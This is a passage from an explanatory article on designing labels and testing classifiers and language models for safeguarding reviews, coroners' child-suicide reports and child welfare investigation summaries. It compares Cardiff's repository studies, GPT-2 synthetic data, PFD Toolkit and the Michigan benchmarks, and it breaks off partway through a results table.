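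When the experts could read three sentences together, their F1 rose to 0.60 and BERT no longer outperformed them. The passages came from different reviews, so the extra context may not explain the whole rise, but Edwards and colleagues reasonably conclude that people need to see the text around a sentence. A fairer comparison would give the experts the same worked examples as the model and score both against labels from a separate group.

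BERT's results showed that a model can reproduce one team's interpretation more closely than newcomers can. This is useful for a growing collection, and Cardiff was expecting another 500 historical reviews. If different people labelled each batch by hand, a change in the totals might reflect a change of staff. A model would label every batch in the same way, though it would also repeat the same mistakes.

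The 2021 study gives some reason to worry about those habits. Two practitioners who worked for the Welsh Government looked at 20 passages and 20 sentences for each theme and discussed whether each was a good example of it. They rejected 43 of the 100 passages and 34 of the 100 sentences. A poor example can still have the right label, so these are not error rates. But if practitioners consider about two in five passages poor examples of their theme, they may be surprised by what a search for that theme returns.

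### What a definition has to settle

The labels on the Michigan records that Qi and colleagues used were much more consistent. Social work students had labelled investigation summaries for earlier studies, with a kappa of 0.84 for domestic violence and 0.80 for substance-related problems. Their task was easier than the Cardiff validators' because they were trained and answered one yes-or-no question about a whole document. But their definitions also settled several questions that the Cardiff themes leave open.

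Label designers have to decide how much proof a label needs. A record may mention drug use only to say that a worker asked about it, or it may contain an allegation, a denial or a positive test. The Michigan definition of substance-related problems requires direct evidence, such as a drug test or observed use, or a credible report. That excludes a bare mention, though readers still have to decide which reports are credible. It also puts a failed drug test and a credible tip from a relative under the same label, so nobody can separate them later without rereading the records.

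The timing of a problem matters just as much. In Michigan, as the example of Ella showed, abuse of a current or former partner counts as domestic violence only if it is an active service need at the time of the investigation, while past substance use still counts. If a father beat the mother and both parents drank heavily, but all of this ended ten years ago, the family would get the substance label but not the domestic violence label.

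Each definition could suit its own purpose, since an agency planning services needs to know who needs help now, while a researcher may want a family's history. But a study that used both labels to measure how often violence and substance problems occur together would be comparing present violence with substance use at any time. The names don't show this difference, and "substance-related problems" is especially misleading because the definition covers use as well as problems. Read literally, it would include a mother who told a caseworker that she had smoked cannabis as a student. The domestic violence definition depends partly on whether a caseworker recorded a need for services, so violence that the worker described but did not treat as a service need could go uncounted.

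A label must also identify the person it describes. Swindon Safeguarding Partnership's *Self neglect and neglect themes and learning from reviews* (2026) summarises a case in which children were suffering neglect and had taken on caring responsibilities, while their mother lacked support for her own self-neglect. The label "neglect" alone would not show whether the record was about her, the children or all of them. The Cardiff mental health theme has the same limitation because it covers anyone involved. It may be adequate for finding reviews to read, but a manager cannot tell from it whether a child or a parent needs treatment.

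The Cardiff sentence test shows why the unit of text matters. Readers should label the same amount of text that the program will process, and a passage's label shouldn't automatically be applied to each sentence in it. For risk factors, the whole document is often the best unit to label, because one clear statement anywhere in it is enough to show that the factor is present. But a bare "yes" on a ten-page document is hard to check. Checking is much quicker if readers, and later the program, are asked to copy out the sentence that supports each label.

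The scheme also needs a way to separate "absent" from "not stated". If an investigation summary doesn't mention a gun, the worker may have asked and found none, or may never have asked. A yes-or-no label turns both into "no". This was less of a problem for the Michigan domestic violence data, because it came only from investigations in which workers had assessed whether violence was present. In ordinary casework, workers may not have asked about violence, and a family nobody asked could look as safe as one where a worker checked and found none.

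### Rewriting a vague label

Suppose an agency's draft scheme includes the label "Alcohol: apply where alcohol is an issue for the family." Readers could reasonably disagree about almost every word. A more usable version might be called "Carer's drinking affecting a child" and have the following rules.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Person | A parent, or another adult who lives with the child or regularly looks after them |
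| Conduct | Drinking that affected the child's care or safety |
| Time | The 12 months before the report of concern |
| Unit of text | The whole investigation summary, with one answer and a copy of the sentence that supports it |
| Other labels | Apply as many others as fit |
| Confirmed | A worker saw it, other direct evidence showed it or the adult admitted it |
| Alleged | Someone reported it, but nobody has confirmed it |
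| Looked for, not found | A worker checked and found no sign of it |
| Not stated | The summary does not deal with the question |

Now suppose that each of these invented sentences is the only mention of alcohol in its summary.

The correct label for "A neighbour says Dad was too drunk to let Maya in after school last Tuesday" is "alleged". The sentence identifies a parent, gives a recent date and describes a clear effect on the child, but it relies on the neighbour's word.

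A record might read, "Mum stopped drinking in 2019, and the worker saw no sign of alcohol on three visits this month." The answer is "looked for, not found", because her earlier drinking falls outside the 12-month period. An agency that cares about relapse could add a separate label for past drinking.

The definition doesn't settle how to label this sentence: "Grandad, who minds the boys most afternoons, smelt of alcohol when the worker called at noon." The grandfather is a regular carer and the worker noticed the smell herself, but the sentence contains nothing about any effect on the boys. One reader might choose "confirmed" and another "not stated". The agency should add a fifth answer, "unclear", for signs of drinking with no recorded effect, and have a second person read those summaries.

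Under the original label, all three families would probably have counted as having an alcohol issue. The new answers also let an agency use the same labels for different purposes. A study of past cases might count only confirmed drinking, while a triage system might also flag the alleged and unclear cases. An agency can easily merge detailed answers later, but it would have to reread the records to split a crude "yes" into more detailed answers.

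But each extra label gives readers another boundary to disagree about and leaves fewer examples of each kind for training and testing. If Cardiff's 3,421 labelled sentences were spread evenly over its 34 sub-themes, each would have about 100, but real data is usually uneven, so some would have fewer. The classifiers in both Cardiff studies predicted only the five top themes.

### Missing themes and changing words

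No set of labels covers everything people will later want to know. Davies and Robinson (2025), in *Capturing evidence on how the Wales Safeguarding Repository is impacting safeguarding review*, surveyed and interviewed a handful of early users of the Welsh collection. One request was for reviews of adults who had neglected their own care, but the repository had no theme for self-neglect. Users had to search for the word, which some reports spelled "self neglect" or "selfneglect". The search still turned up many earlier recommendations on the subject in one region, so the reviewers could ask what had come of them instead of writing them again.

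If users keep searching for a subject that has no label, the scheme probably needs one. One practitioner tried asking Microsoft Copilot to sort a large set of recommendations into topics. This could suggest labels that nobody had thought of, but someone would still have to define them and apply them to the old reports. Otherwise, a search by theme would find self-neglect only in reports added after the label was created, and the problem would wrongly look new.

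The words in the records change too. Davies and Robinson give the example of "contextual safeguarding", a newer term for work on dangers outside the home, such as in a child's peer group or neighbourhood. Older reviews may describe the same dangers without using the phrase. Child sexual exploitation may appear as "CSE", and the term overlaps with others such as "grooming gang". The children's charity NSPCC now argues for saying "non-recent" abuse instead of "historic" abuse, in *Why we should talk about non-recent instead of historic abuse*.

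Language models cope with such changes better than keyword rules do, but they can still make mistakes. A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples written in a particular period, and local usage can mislead any model. Qi and colleagues point out that Michigan workers may write "reunification", "return home" or "family preservation" for related outcomes. A scheme should therefore define a label by what happened and list familiar terms only as examples. Its maintainers should also record when a definition changes, so that later researchers can distinguish changes in families' lives from changes in the definition.

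### Why "neglect" is so hard to label

Neglect is one of the most common subjects in safeguarding reviews, but even people find its official definition hard to apply. England's statutory guidance defines it as a persistent failure to meet a child's basic physical or psychological needs that is likely to seriously impair the child's health or development. Readers have to decide how often a failure must happen to count as persistent, and how bad its likely effects must be to count as serious.

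In April 2026 the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, which oversees reviews of serious cases in England, published a study of neglect called *Why did it take so long to respond?* The study drew on 100 rapid reviews and 34 full practice reviews, according to Wokingham Borough Council's *Safeguarding Updates*. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Child safeguarding panel calls for clarification of legal definitions of neglect*, the Panel found that professionals interpreted "persistence" and "serious impairment" inconsistently, which delayed help for children. The Panel asked the government to clarify the terms and, if necessary, update the legal definitions.

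A team building a classifier can't wait for that, but if it copies the statutory wording into its labels, it will import the same disagreement. The definition also varies within the UK, so the same missed hospital appointment could count as neglect in one nation but not in another. The NSPCC has pointed out that the Welsh and Northern Irish definitions do not mention persistence, and that Scotland's does but stresses that a single instance can cause significant harm (Community Care's *Response to neglect ‘slow and inadequate’ due to high thresholds* covers the comparison).

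Labelling narrower facts may work better. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's quick guide for practitioners, *Recognising different types of child neglect*, divides neglect into types and gives signs of each. Physical neglect might show in persistent nappy rash or a lack of bedding, environmental neglect in vermin or broken appliances, and medical neglect in missed appointments or untreated injuries. Two readers are far more likely to agree that a note mentions a missed appointment than that it describes neglect.

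Narrow labels also help social workers identify persistent neglect, which no single note can show. The Panel criticised agencies for responding to separate episodes and missing the harm that built up. A classifier that reads one note at a time and labels it "neglect: no" would repeat that mistake. If it recorded each missed appointment or empty fridge with a date, a social worker could see the pattern and judge whether it amounts to neglect.

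Signs of neglect don't prove neglect. A child may have no bed because the parents can't afford one, and the Panel found that practitioners struggled to separate poverty from a parent's failure to provide care. It also found that they were reluctant to name neglect, especially where a family was poor or a parent was vulnerable. A program that looks only for the word "neglect" will miss those cases. Inferring neglect from the signs will catch more of them, but it will also mislabel some families whose main problem is money. Separate labels for the unmet need and its cause would at least let people record that a child has no bed without having to decide whether the parents are neglectful.

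Broad labels also make trends hard to interpret. Brandon, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic analysis of neglect in serious case reviews in England*, found neglect in 60 percent of 139 reviews from 2009 to 2011, a much higher share than previously understood. The Panel's annual report recorded neglect in 60 percent of 274 rapid reviews from 2024–25. These matching figures are weak evidence that the rate of neglect stayed the same, because the first comes from full reviews and the second from short early ones, and the people reading them may have used different thresholds for neglect.

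### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

The highest score a model could reach is above the level of agreement between human readers. People often treat the two as equal, and so expect a kappa of no more than 0.40 from a program if experts reach only 0.40. Human error does limit a model's score, because a program can't predict which label a tired reader will tick by mistake, but the limit is still higher than the human score.

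Suppose a label truly applies to half of a set of records, and two readers each make random mistakes in 10 percent of them. The readers agree on 82 percent of records, because both are right on 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is 50 percent, so their kappa is 0.64. A program that was always right would agree with either reader on 90 percent of records, for a kappa of 0.80. In this simple case, the highest kappa a program can reach against either reader is the square root of the kappa between the two readers. Even if the readers' kappa were only 0.40, a program could reach about 0.63.

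The Michigan results also show that the human score is no hard limit. On substance-related problems, the best local models reached a kappa of 0.94 against the reference labels, compared with 0.80 between the students. (The comparison is loose, because Qi and colleagues tested the models on a balanced selection of cases, and the students had read a more natural mix.)

Readers disagree partly because they make random mistakes and partly because they apply different rules. One reader may always count past violence and another never count it, and both may be perfectly consistent. A model could learn to match either reader almost exactly, so this kind of disagreement doesn't limit its score, but a high score would show only whose rule it had learned. Much of the gap between the Cardiff validators and the scheme's creators seems to come from different rules. A larger model won't fix that, because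 the fault is in the label.

Some texts are ambiguous. Good readers would disagree on how to label the note about Ella even with a careful definition, because it contains too little detail about the shouting. Forcing them to choose "yes" or "no" would produce tidy data but hide the doubt. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks use cases with clear answers and can't show how a model handles ambiguous ones.

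When two readers label a record differently, they should explain why before anyone looks at the model's answers, because the remedy depends on the cause. If one reader missed a line, a second reading will fix the error. If they interpret the definition differently, the definition needs another rule. If both accept that the text supports either answer, "unclear" is the right label. New readers should then test the revised scheme on new records, since the people who wrote the rules already know what they meant.

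People can apply a label consistently even when it isn't useful. If an agency defined "medical neglect" as "the record mentions two missed appointments in six months", readers would agree almost perfectly and the agency could report an excellent kappa, but the label would miss children whose parents never made an appointment.

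## Sorting reviews of serious incidents into themes

The Cardiff team wrote its label scheme for the Wales Safeguarding Repository, which brings Welsh safeguarding reviews together in one searchable place. Without it, an official who wanted to know how often a problem had come up across Wales had to request reports from every regional safeguarding board and read them. The Welsh Government commissioned the Repository after two reports in 2018 called for better coordination of reviews. In *What do previous safeguarding reviews tell us about 'best practice' across Wales?*, Howells and Davies (2025) counted 183 reviews in the Repository in July 2025: 87 child practice reviews, 45 adult practice reviews, 34 domestic homicide reviews, 14 reviews of homicides by people known to mental health services, and three of the new single reviews.

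Early users asked broad questions about past cases. Health officials preparing evidence for the Covid inquiry wanted child practice reviews involving non-accidental injuries, because the NHS doesn't routinely collect figures on these injuries, according to Davies and Robinson. A government policy team asked for cases of child sexual exploitation after ministers in London announced an inquiry into grooming gangs. In this kind of search, a missing label does more harm than a wrongly applied one. Users can open an irrelevant review and dismiss it, but they have no reason to look for a relevant review that the search doesn't return.

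### A scheme that began with homicides

Cardiff University's team based the first version of the scheme on 29 domestic homicide reviews from Wales and England, according to *The Wales Safeguarding Repository* (2019). An undergraduate politics student labelled the reports by hand while a doctoral student in computer science worked on automatic labelling. The team then added 29 mental health homicide reviews to test whether the scheme still worked. It left the concepts needed for child and adult practice reviews to a later stage, for which it was still seeking funding.

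The sub-themes that Edwards and colleagues listed in 2021 still reflect this origin. "Indicative behaviour" includes stalking, weapons, harassment and controlling behaviour. "Child safeguarding" is one of the "indicative circumstances", alongside debt, bereavement and homelessness, so the scheme classes a child at risk as a circumstance of an adult's life. It has no sub-theme for neglect or for physical or sexual abuse of a child. High accuracy on these labels would therefore be only indirect evidence that a program could sort child practice reviews by what happened to the child.

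The live Repository's themes have evidently changed since 2021. Davies and Robinson mention a theme for poor record keeping, which is not on the 2021 list. The published research describes earlier versions of the system, and no accuracy figures for the live labels appear to be public.

### Learning from 27 reviews

In a 2020 study, Edwards and colleagues compared three main kinds of classifier on the five top themes. The baseline, Naive Bayes, counts words and pairs of words and calculates which themes they are most typical of. The second, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the lists across a sentence. The third, BERT, also represents words as lists of numbers, but the numbers for each word depend on the words around it.

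The 27 reviews contained 3,421 sentences. The team trained the classifiers on 2,736 and tested them on the other 685. It then tested them again on 300 sentences from reviews it had not used for training.

| Classifier | Same reviews: micro-F1 | Same reviews: average F1 of the themes | New reviews: average F1 of the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
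| BERT | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

(The last column averages the published scores for each theme. The paper's own averages are slightly different, at 0.52, 0.53 and 0.58.)

BERT scored highest overall, but by a small margin for a far more complex model. On new reviews it beat the word-counting baseline by three points, or by six using the paper's own averages. The baseline did better than BERT on the theme "indicative circumstances", as did fastText on "contact with agencies".

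Some of the improvement over simpler methods came from learning the vocabulary of the reviews. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a sentence about police receiving information that someone was selling crack. A version of fastText that learned word meanings from general web text assigned the wrong theme, probably because "crack" usually means something else there. A version that learned them from the reviews assigned the correct theme, even though the collection was tiny.

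On the 685 sentences, BERT had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.73, so 44 percent of the labels it assigned were wrong, and it missed 27 percent of the labels it should have assigned. The error rates are different for whole reviews, which are what most users want to find. If a review discusses debt in three sentences and the classifier has an independent 73 percent chance of catching each, it will miss all three only 2 percent of the time. But each sentence is also another chance for a false positive. The average review in the study had 127 sentences, and a classifier that wrongly added a theme to one sentence in 20 would add it at least once to almost every review. A search tool can reduce this problem by ranking reviews by the number of matching sentences, or by showing users the sentences so they can judge for themselves.

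When trained on only a few hundred sentences, BERT did worse than Naive Bayes. Its score almost doubled as the team added more, while the Naive Bayes score changed much less, especially after the first thousand. Training on many single sentences also worked better than training on fewer, longer passages, even when the test used short paragraphs. An agency with a few days of expert time would therefore have been wise, in 2020, to start with Naive Bayes. It would also have struggled with rare themes. BERT's F1 on the 685 test sentences was 0.39 for "mental health issues", which had 316 training sentences, and 0.71 for "contact with agencies", which had 1,281.

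### Using GPT-2 to write training examples

Labelled examples were scarce because only experts could produce them, so the Cardiff researchers tried to generate more. For the 2021 study, Edwards and colleagues used GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, to write synthetic training examples, which are texts that imitate real labelled ones.

The researchers started with five or ten real examples of each theme and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each theme's examples. They gave each copy a real text and had it generate similar ones, then trained a fastText classifier on the real and generated texts combined. They used separate copies to try to keep the labels correct. When a single copy learned from all the themes, it could generate text that belonged to a different theme from the text it was given, and the classifier then learned from a wrongly labelled example.

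The choice of seeds also mattered. The team tried picking them at random, spreading them across the sub-themes and choosing the texts with the most nouns. It also tried seeds approved by the two Welsh Government practitioners, who had rejected 43 of 100 passages as poor examples. The table gives micro-F1 for the version that started with five real examples. The team had removed every text with more than one theme, so micro-F1 here is the share of test items that the classifier labelled correctly.

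| Training examples for each theme | Passages | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 real | 0.326 | 0.242 |
| 5 real and 10 synthetic, random seeds | 0.302 | 0.326 |
| 5 real and 10 synthetic, approved seeds picked at random | 0.386 | 0.375 |
| 5 real and 10 synthetic, approved seeds with the most nouns | 0.435 | 0.298 |
| 15 real | 0.337 | 0.452 |
| All the real training data | 0.463 | 0.505 |

On passages, the best synthetic mixture raised the score from 0.326 to 0.435, or from about 93 correct answers to about 124 on a test set of only 284 items. Scores in this range have a margin of error of roughly six points either way on a test this small. The gain is probably too large to be pure luck, but 0.435 was also the highest of 14 results with GPT-2 and five real passages per theme, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. The other three results with approved seeds, at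 0.386, 0.389 and 0.404, are a safer guide. The sentence scores are another reason for caution, because the mixture that scored highest on passages scored lowest of the three synthetic mixtures on sentences, at 0.298 against 0.326 for random seeds.

Surprisingly, ten synthetic passages per theme helped more than ten extra real ones, which raised the score only to 0.337. The most likely explanation is the choice of seeds. Synthetic passages generated from random seeds left the classifier slightly worse off than no extra passages. The extra real passages were also chosen at random, and the practitioners would probably have rejected about two in five of them. The benefit may therefore have come from the practitioners' judgement, with GPT-2 adding little. The team could have tested this by adding the approved passages themselves to the training data, but it reported no such comparison. For sentences,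 real examples helped much more than synthetic ones, so the study does not support replacing real examples with synthetic ones.

One seed described a woman with a long history of depression who had received antidepressants and counselling referrals. The GPT-2 copy for "indicative circumstances" turned this into a story about a woman who moved from Los Angeles to New York in the early 1970s and became depressed. The invented move does little harm to a classifier, though nobody should store such a text where a reader could mistake it for a real case. The label is a bigger worry, because many readers would file the seed under "mental health issues", and each imitation repeats the questionable choice of "indicative circumstances". Newer generators write far more convincing text, but they would copy a bad label just the same.

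### Fine-tuning against prompting in 2024

By 2024, prompting offered another way to deal with the shortage of examples. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 16 collections of text, including a larger set of safeguarding sentences, with 5,719 for training and 3,496 for testing. RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and Flan-T5 is a fairly small model trained to follow instructions.

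| Model and method | Five themes: micro-F1 | Five themes: macro-F1 | Ten sub-themes: micro-F1 | Ten sub-themes: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on all the training data | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.718 | 0.515 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on one example per label | 0.601 | 0.589 | 0.247 | 0.201 |
| Flan-T5, prompted with one example per label | 0.392 | 0.360 | 0.281 | 0.265 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted without examples | 0.369 | 0.340 | 0.359 | 0.366 |

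Fine-tuning performed best by a wide margin on the five themes. On the ten sub-themes, RoBERTa scored 36 points higher than GPT-3.5 on micro-F1 but only 15 points higher on macro-F1, probably because RoBERTa did worse on the rarer sub-themes.

The comparison put the prompted models at a disadvantage. They had to choose which themes best described a sentence, but the published prompt for the safeguarding data listed the themes without definitions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.912 on a set of BBC news stories, where the topic names are largely self-explanatory. Nobody could tell from the name alone what the Cardiff team meant by "indicative circumstances", or that "reflections" meant lessons from the review. RoBERTa could learn the meanings from thousands of labelled sentences. The gap between 0.905 and 0.369 is therefore due partly to the method and partly to how much information each model had about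 what the labels meant.

Definitions might not close the gap completely, because a prompted model would still lack the original team's unwritten labelling habits. Where a well-instructed model's labels still differ from the reference labels, the difference may reveal a rule that nobody wrote down.

The scores of 0.64 in 2020 and 0.905 in 2024 are not comparable, so the rise cannot be read as four years of progress. The later study used a bigger model and nearly three times as many sentences. Edwards and Camacho-Collados also do not explain how they divided the sentences between training and testing. If sentences from one review, or even one passage, were in both sets, the test was easier than labelling a new review would be. RoBERTa scored 0.601 after a single example per theme, while BERT needed 2,736 sentences to reach 0.64 in 2020 and did badly with a few hundred, so the two tests were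 probably not equally difficult.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and there seems to be no published test of a newer model on the Cardiff data. Evidence from another task suggests that its score is a poor guide to how current models would perform. *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (Pedersen, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models assign modern disease codes to causes of death from British registers of 1861 to 1901. GPT-3.5 chose the right code for 69 percent of causes, GPT-4 for 83 percent and conventional machine learning for 89 percent. The language models did worse on archaic terms, and a general model may have similar trouble with an agency's local jargon. Anyone choosing a method for safeguarding reviews should run a new test, with full definitions in the prompt, before deciding whether fine-tuning is worth the labelling effort.

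### Repeating a manual review of child suicides

A more recent model has been tested on a closely related kind of document. When a coroner in England or Wales investigates a death and believes that action could prevent others, they must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to whoever could act. For *Prevention of future death reports for suicide in children in England and Wales* (2025), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) studied these reports by hand and found 37, published between January 2015 and November 2023, about suicides of people aged 18 or under.

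The ONS researchers found the Prevention of Future Death reports through the category tags on the judiciary's website. According to *A thematic analysis of Prevention of Future Death reports for children* (Sharland, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, a report needed the tag "child death" and a second tag for either suicide or a mental health related death. If the second tag was for a mental health related death, the researchers checked that the death was a suicide. One researcher then read all 37 reports and sorted the coroners' 145 concerns into six themes and 23 sub-themes. A second researcher repeated the analysis. The two agreed on 66 percent of the codes at first and on 99 percent after discussion.

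Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, tried to repeat this work with a program called PFD Toolkit. They collected all 4,249 reports published from July 2013 to November 2023 instead of relying on tags. Many were scanned images, so a model first converted the pages into text. The program then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to check whether each report concerned a child's suicide. Coroners don't have to record age, and Sharland and colleagues found it missing in 10 of 36 cases, so the model could infer age from clues such as a mention of school Year 10 or recent contact with child mental health services. For each report that passed this screening, the model answered true or false for every type of recipient and each of the 23 sub-themes. The program can also extract the text that supports each answer.

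The program found 72 reports, which Osian and colleagues describe as almost twice the ONS count. Ten of those date from before 2015, outside the period the ONS studied. Excluding them leaves 62 reports against the ONS's 37, which is still two-thirds more.

#### How far to trust the extra cases

Three clinicians, all members of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, read the 72 reports that the program had selected and 72 that it had rejected, without knowing the program's answers. The clinicians agreed substantially with one another, with a kappa of 0.77 on a version of the measure for three readers. After they settled their differences, the program's answers matched theirs on 91 percent of the reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

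The paper does not divide the remaining 13 disagreements into false positives and missed cases, but they can't account for the whole difference from the ONS count. Even if all 13 were false positives from the ONS period, 49 of the 62 reports would remain, 12 more than the ONS found.

The number of missed cases is much harder to estimate. The program rejected 4,177 reports, and the clinicians read 72 of them. If those 72 were a random sample, each missed case among them would represent about 58 in the full collection. The figure would be lower if the researchers made the test harder by picking reports that looked like child suicides. Nobody can calculate the program's recall without knowing how the researchers chose the 72 reports and how many of the 13 errors were among them. The kappa of 0.82 also comes from a sample that was half positive, whereas the program selected fewer than 2 percent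 of reports in the full collection.

The model's main gain came from searching the full text of every report, which was too slow to do by hand. The ONS researchers never opened most of the untagged reports, so the comparison does not show that the model read more accurately than they did. The ONS had warned that its search would miss reports with incomplete tags, and Osian and colleagues cite earlier research that found no category tag on around 70 percent of reports. A keyword search followed by human reading might have found many of the same cases.

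Some of the extra cases may also reflect a broader definition. Where a coroner had not recorded suicidal intent, the clinicians decided on the balance of probabilities, while the ONS relied mainly on tags. Recent contact with child mental health services is also an imperfect guide to age, since a 19-year-old may have only just left them. The ONS did not publish its list of 37 reports, so Osian and colleagues could compare only the totals, and their program may have missed some of the original 37 while finding others.

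The extra reports are still valuable for studying past cases. A researcher can read 62 candidates in a few days and discard the false ones, but would not find the reports missing from a search by tag. Neither total measures how many children died by suicide, because coroners issue these reports in only a small share of cases.

#### The themes had no such check

The clinicians checked only whether each report concerned a child's suicide. They did not check the 23 sub-themes, even though these are harder to apply and are what a policymaker would want to use. Two experienced researchers had initially agreed on only two-thirds of their codes.

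The ONS found that 12 of its 37 reports went to a professional body, while the program found only 8 in its larger set of 72. If the larger set includes most of the original reports, the two teams must have labelled some of the same recipients differently. The ONS had not defined "professional body", so Osian and colleagues wrote their own definition, which covered organisations with statutory responsibility for a profession. A reader who didn't know this might conclude from the comparison that coroners rarely write to professional bodies.

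The sub-theme totals are even less comparable. The ONS counted every mention of a concern, while the program counted each report once. The ONS recorded nine mentions of internet content and controls, and the program found the subject in four reports. Those figures could describe the same evidence, or the program could have missed several cases. In a fair test, people and the program would apply the same definitions to the same reports, and the researchers would publish the errors for each sub-theme.

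The whole analysis (screening, coding and producing the tables) ran in 8 minutes and 16 seconds, compared with months for a manual review. The run time excludes building the software, the clinicians' reading and the ONS researchers' work developing the 23 sub-themes, which the program needed as its coding scheme. The saving grows each time someone asks a new question of the same collection, but people still have to decide what to ask and check the answers.

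The team could send the coroners' reports to OpenAI's cloud service because they are public and already redacted. An agency may not be able to do the same with unpublished reviews, but PFD Toolkit can also work with local models.

### Grouping recommendations with Copilot

Most practitioners will never build a classifier, but many already have a general-purpose AI assistant on their work computer. Davies and Robinson describe a practitioner who used Microsoft Copilot to sort a large set of Repository recommendations into topics, to help decide what to search for next. They do not indicate that anyone checked the groups.

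For that purpose, a light check may be enough. A poor group wastes one search, and the practitioner can return to the original list. But the practitioner may never search for a subject that is missing from Copilot's groups. The groups should be checked more strictly if they are used as evidence. Another early user turned coded recommendations into a graph of the most common themes. If a safeguarding board used a graph like that to choose its training priorities, an error in the groups could change what staff learn.

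A generative model can leave items out of a long list, repeat them or merge two into one, so the practitioner should number the recommendations before entering them and ask the model to return the numbers under each heading. A spreadsheet can then show whether every number has come back, and the original wording stays intact.

The groups also need definitions. For example, this invented recommendation could belong under training, recording, domestic abuse or information sharing: "The health board should train midwives to record disclosures of domestic abuse and share them with children's services." If Copilot can assign only one group, the size of each group depends on an unexplained choice. Letting a recommendation belong to several groups is more accurate, as long as readers know that the totals will add up to more than the number of recommendations.

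A second person should then sort a random sample using the definitions, without seeing Copilot's answers. If this check finds no errors in 50 recommendations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, or 18 in a set of 300. That is good enough for a rough picture but not for a claim that a subject never came up. Another easy test is to run the request again with the recommendations in a different order. Groups that change substantially depend too much on chance to be ranked.

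Howells and Davies used a slower method for their study of good practice. One researcher searched all 183 reviews in NVivo for phrases such as "good practice", added search terms as she found other wordings, and sorted the extracts by hand into five themes. She discussed the codes regularly with a supervisor, and Howells and Davies acknowledge that another researcher might have produced different themes. The search would have missed praise that used none of the terms, but readers can trace each theme back to named reviews and quotations. A practitioner who uses Copilot can make themes traceable too by keeping the prompt, the numbered list and the output together, provided the Welsh Government's confidentiality rules allow the text to be entered into the tool.

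## Detecting risk factors in investigation records

Safeguarding reviews cover only the most serious cases, but agencies write investigation summaries about far more families. Perron and colleagues point out that child welfare databases usually record substance use, if at all, as a single yes or no. An agency that wants to know whether alcohol or opioids affect more of its families has to look in the summaries. Much of the published work on using language models to extract this kind of information comes from one network of researchers, based mainly at the University of Michigan and in Zurich and Ulm.

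### From summary to label

The method has five parts: an investigation summary, a written definition of the risk factor, a prompt, a structured answer and a supporting quotation. The model replies in JSON, a text format with named fields, so other software can copy the answer into a table.

Perron and colleagues use two prompts. With the first, the model decides whether the summary shows any substance-related problem. If it does, the model uses the second to check for seven categories of substance at once. The second prompt lists drug names, typical behaviour, physical evidence and slang for each category. The model must answer "Present" or "Absent" for each category and copy one to five short phrases from the summary to support each "Present".

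An invented summary contains this passage: "Mum tested positive for methamphetamine on 3 June. She takes Suboxone from a treatment clinic and has a prescription for Xanax. Dad denies drinking." Suboxone treats opioid addiction, and Xanax is a sedative. The prompt's rules give these answers.

| Category | Answer | Supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Present | "tested positive for methamphetamine" |
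| Opioids | Present | "takes Suboxone" |
| Sedatives | Present | "prescription for Xanax" |
| Alcohol | Unclear | "denies drinking" |
| Cannabis, hallucinogens, inhalants | Absent | None |

The prompt counts treatment and recovery as "Present", so the opioid label covers both a mother who injects heroin and one who has stopped. An ordinary prescription for an opioid or a sedative also counts, but one for a stimulant counts only if there are signs of misuse. It is unclear how to label the father's denial, because the prompt counts any clear mention of a substance and has no rule for denials. "Dope" appears in the slang for both cannabis and heroin. Labels like these can show how often a substance comes up in an agency's records, but they would be a poor way to count the parents who need treatment.

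### Keyword lists and word counts

Earlier systems searched for particular words. Hanson, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initial development of tools to identify child abuse and neglect*, worked with child abuse experts to list 133 terms, then searched for them in notes from American children's clinics. They refined the search rules until 93.8 percent of the flags in one set of notes were correct. On notes from other patients, that share fell to 71.4 percent.

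Other teams trained statistical models on labelled records. Annapragada, Donaruma-Kwoh and colleagues (2021), in *A natural language processing and deep learning approach to identify child abuse*, used hospital notes on 867 children, 55 percent of whom the hospital's child abuse team had judged to be victims of physical abuse. The model saw only notes written before that team met the child. A version that weighted words by how often they appeared was right about 90 percent of the children, against 77 percent for a version based on 88 phrases that a doctor had chosen. (Both figures average the best of ten attempts on each test set, so they are somewhat flattering.)

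The abbreviation "CPS", for child protective services, was among the words that most influenced the model's first version in abuse cases, so that version may have partly detected that staff were already worried. When the team ran it on the notes of adults in intensive care, it wrongly flagged 81 percent of them for child abuse. Its word weights were of little use outside a group of children already suspected of being abused.

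Researchers then began using prompted generative models. In a 2024 study that Lukmanjaya and colleagues cite, Perron and others used locally run models to find substance-related problems in investigation summaries and reported F1 scores of 89 to 95 percent. The study left open how small a model could do this and whether the method would work for other risk factors.

### The Michigan benchmark

Qi and colleagues built four tests from Michigan summaries written between 2016 and 2018. Each test has one yes-or-no label (substance-related problems, domestic violence, firearms or opioids) and 500 records, half with the label and half without. The team ran models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

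Each Qwen3 model worked in two modes. It answered immediately in standard mode, while in extended reasoning mode it first wrote out intermediate steps, which took 3 to 12 times as long. The table gives Cohen's kappa for standard mode, then for extended reasoning mode.

| Model | Substance problems | Domestic violence | Firearms | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.39 / 0.85 | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
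| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.45 / 0.81 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.80 | 0.31 / 0.87 |
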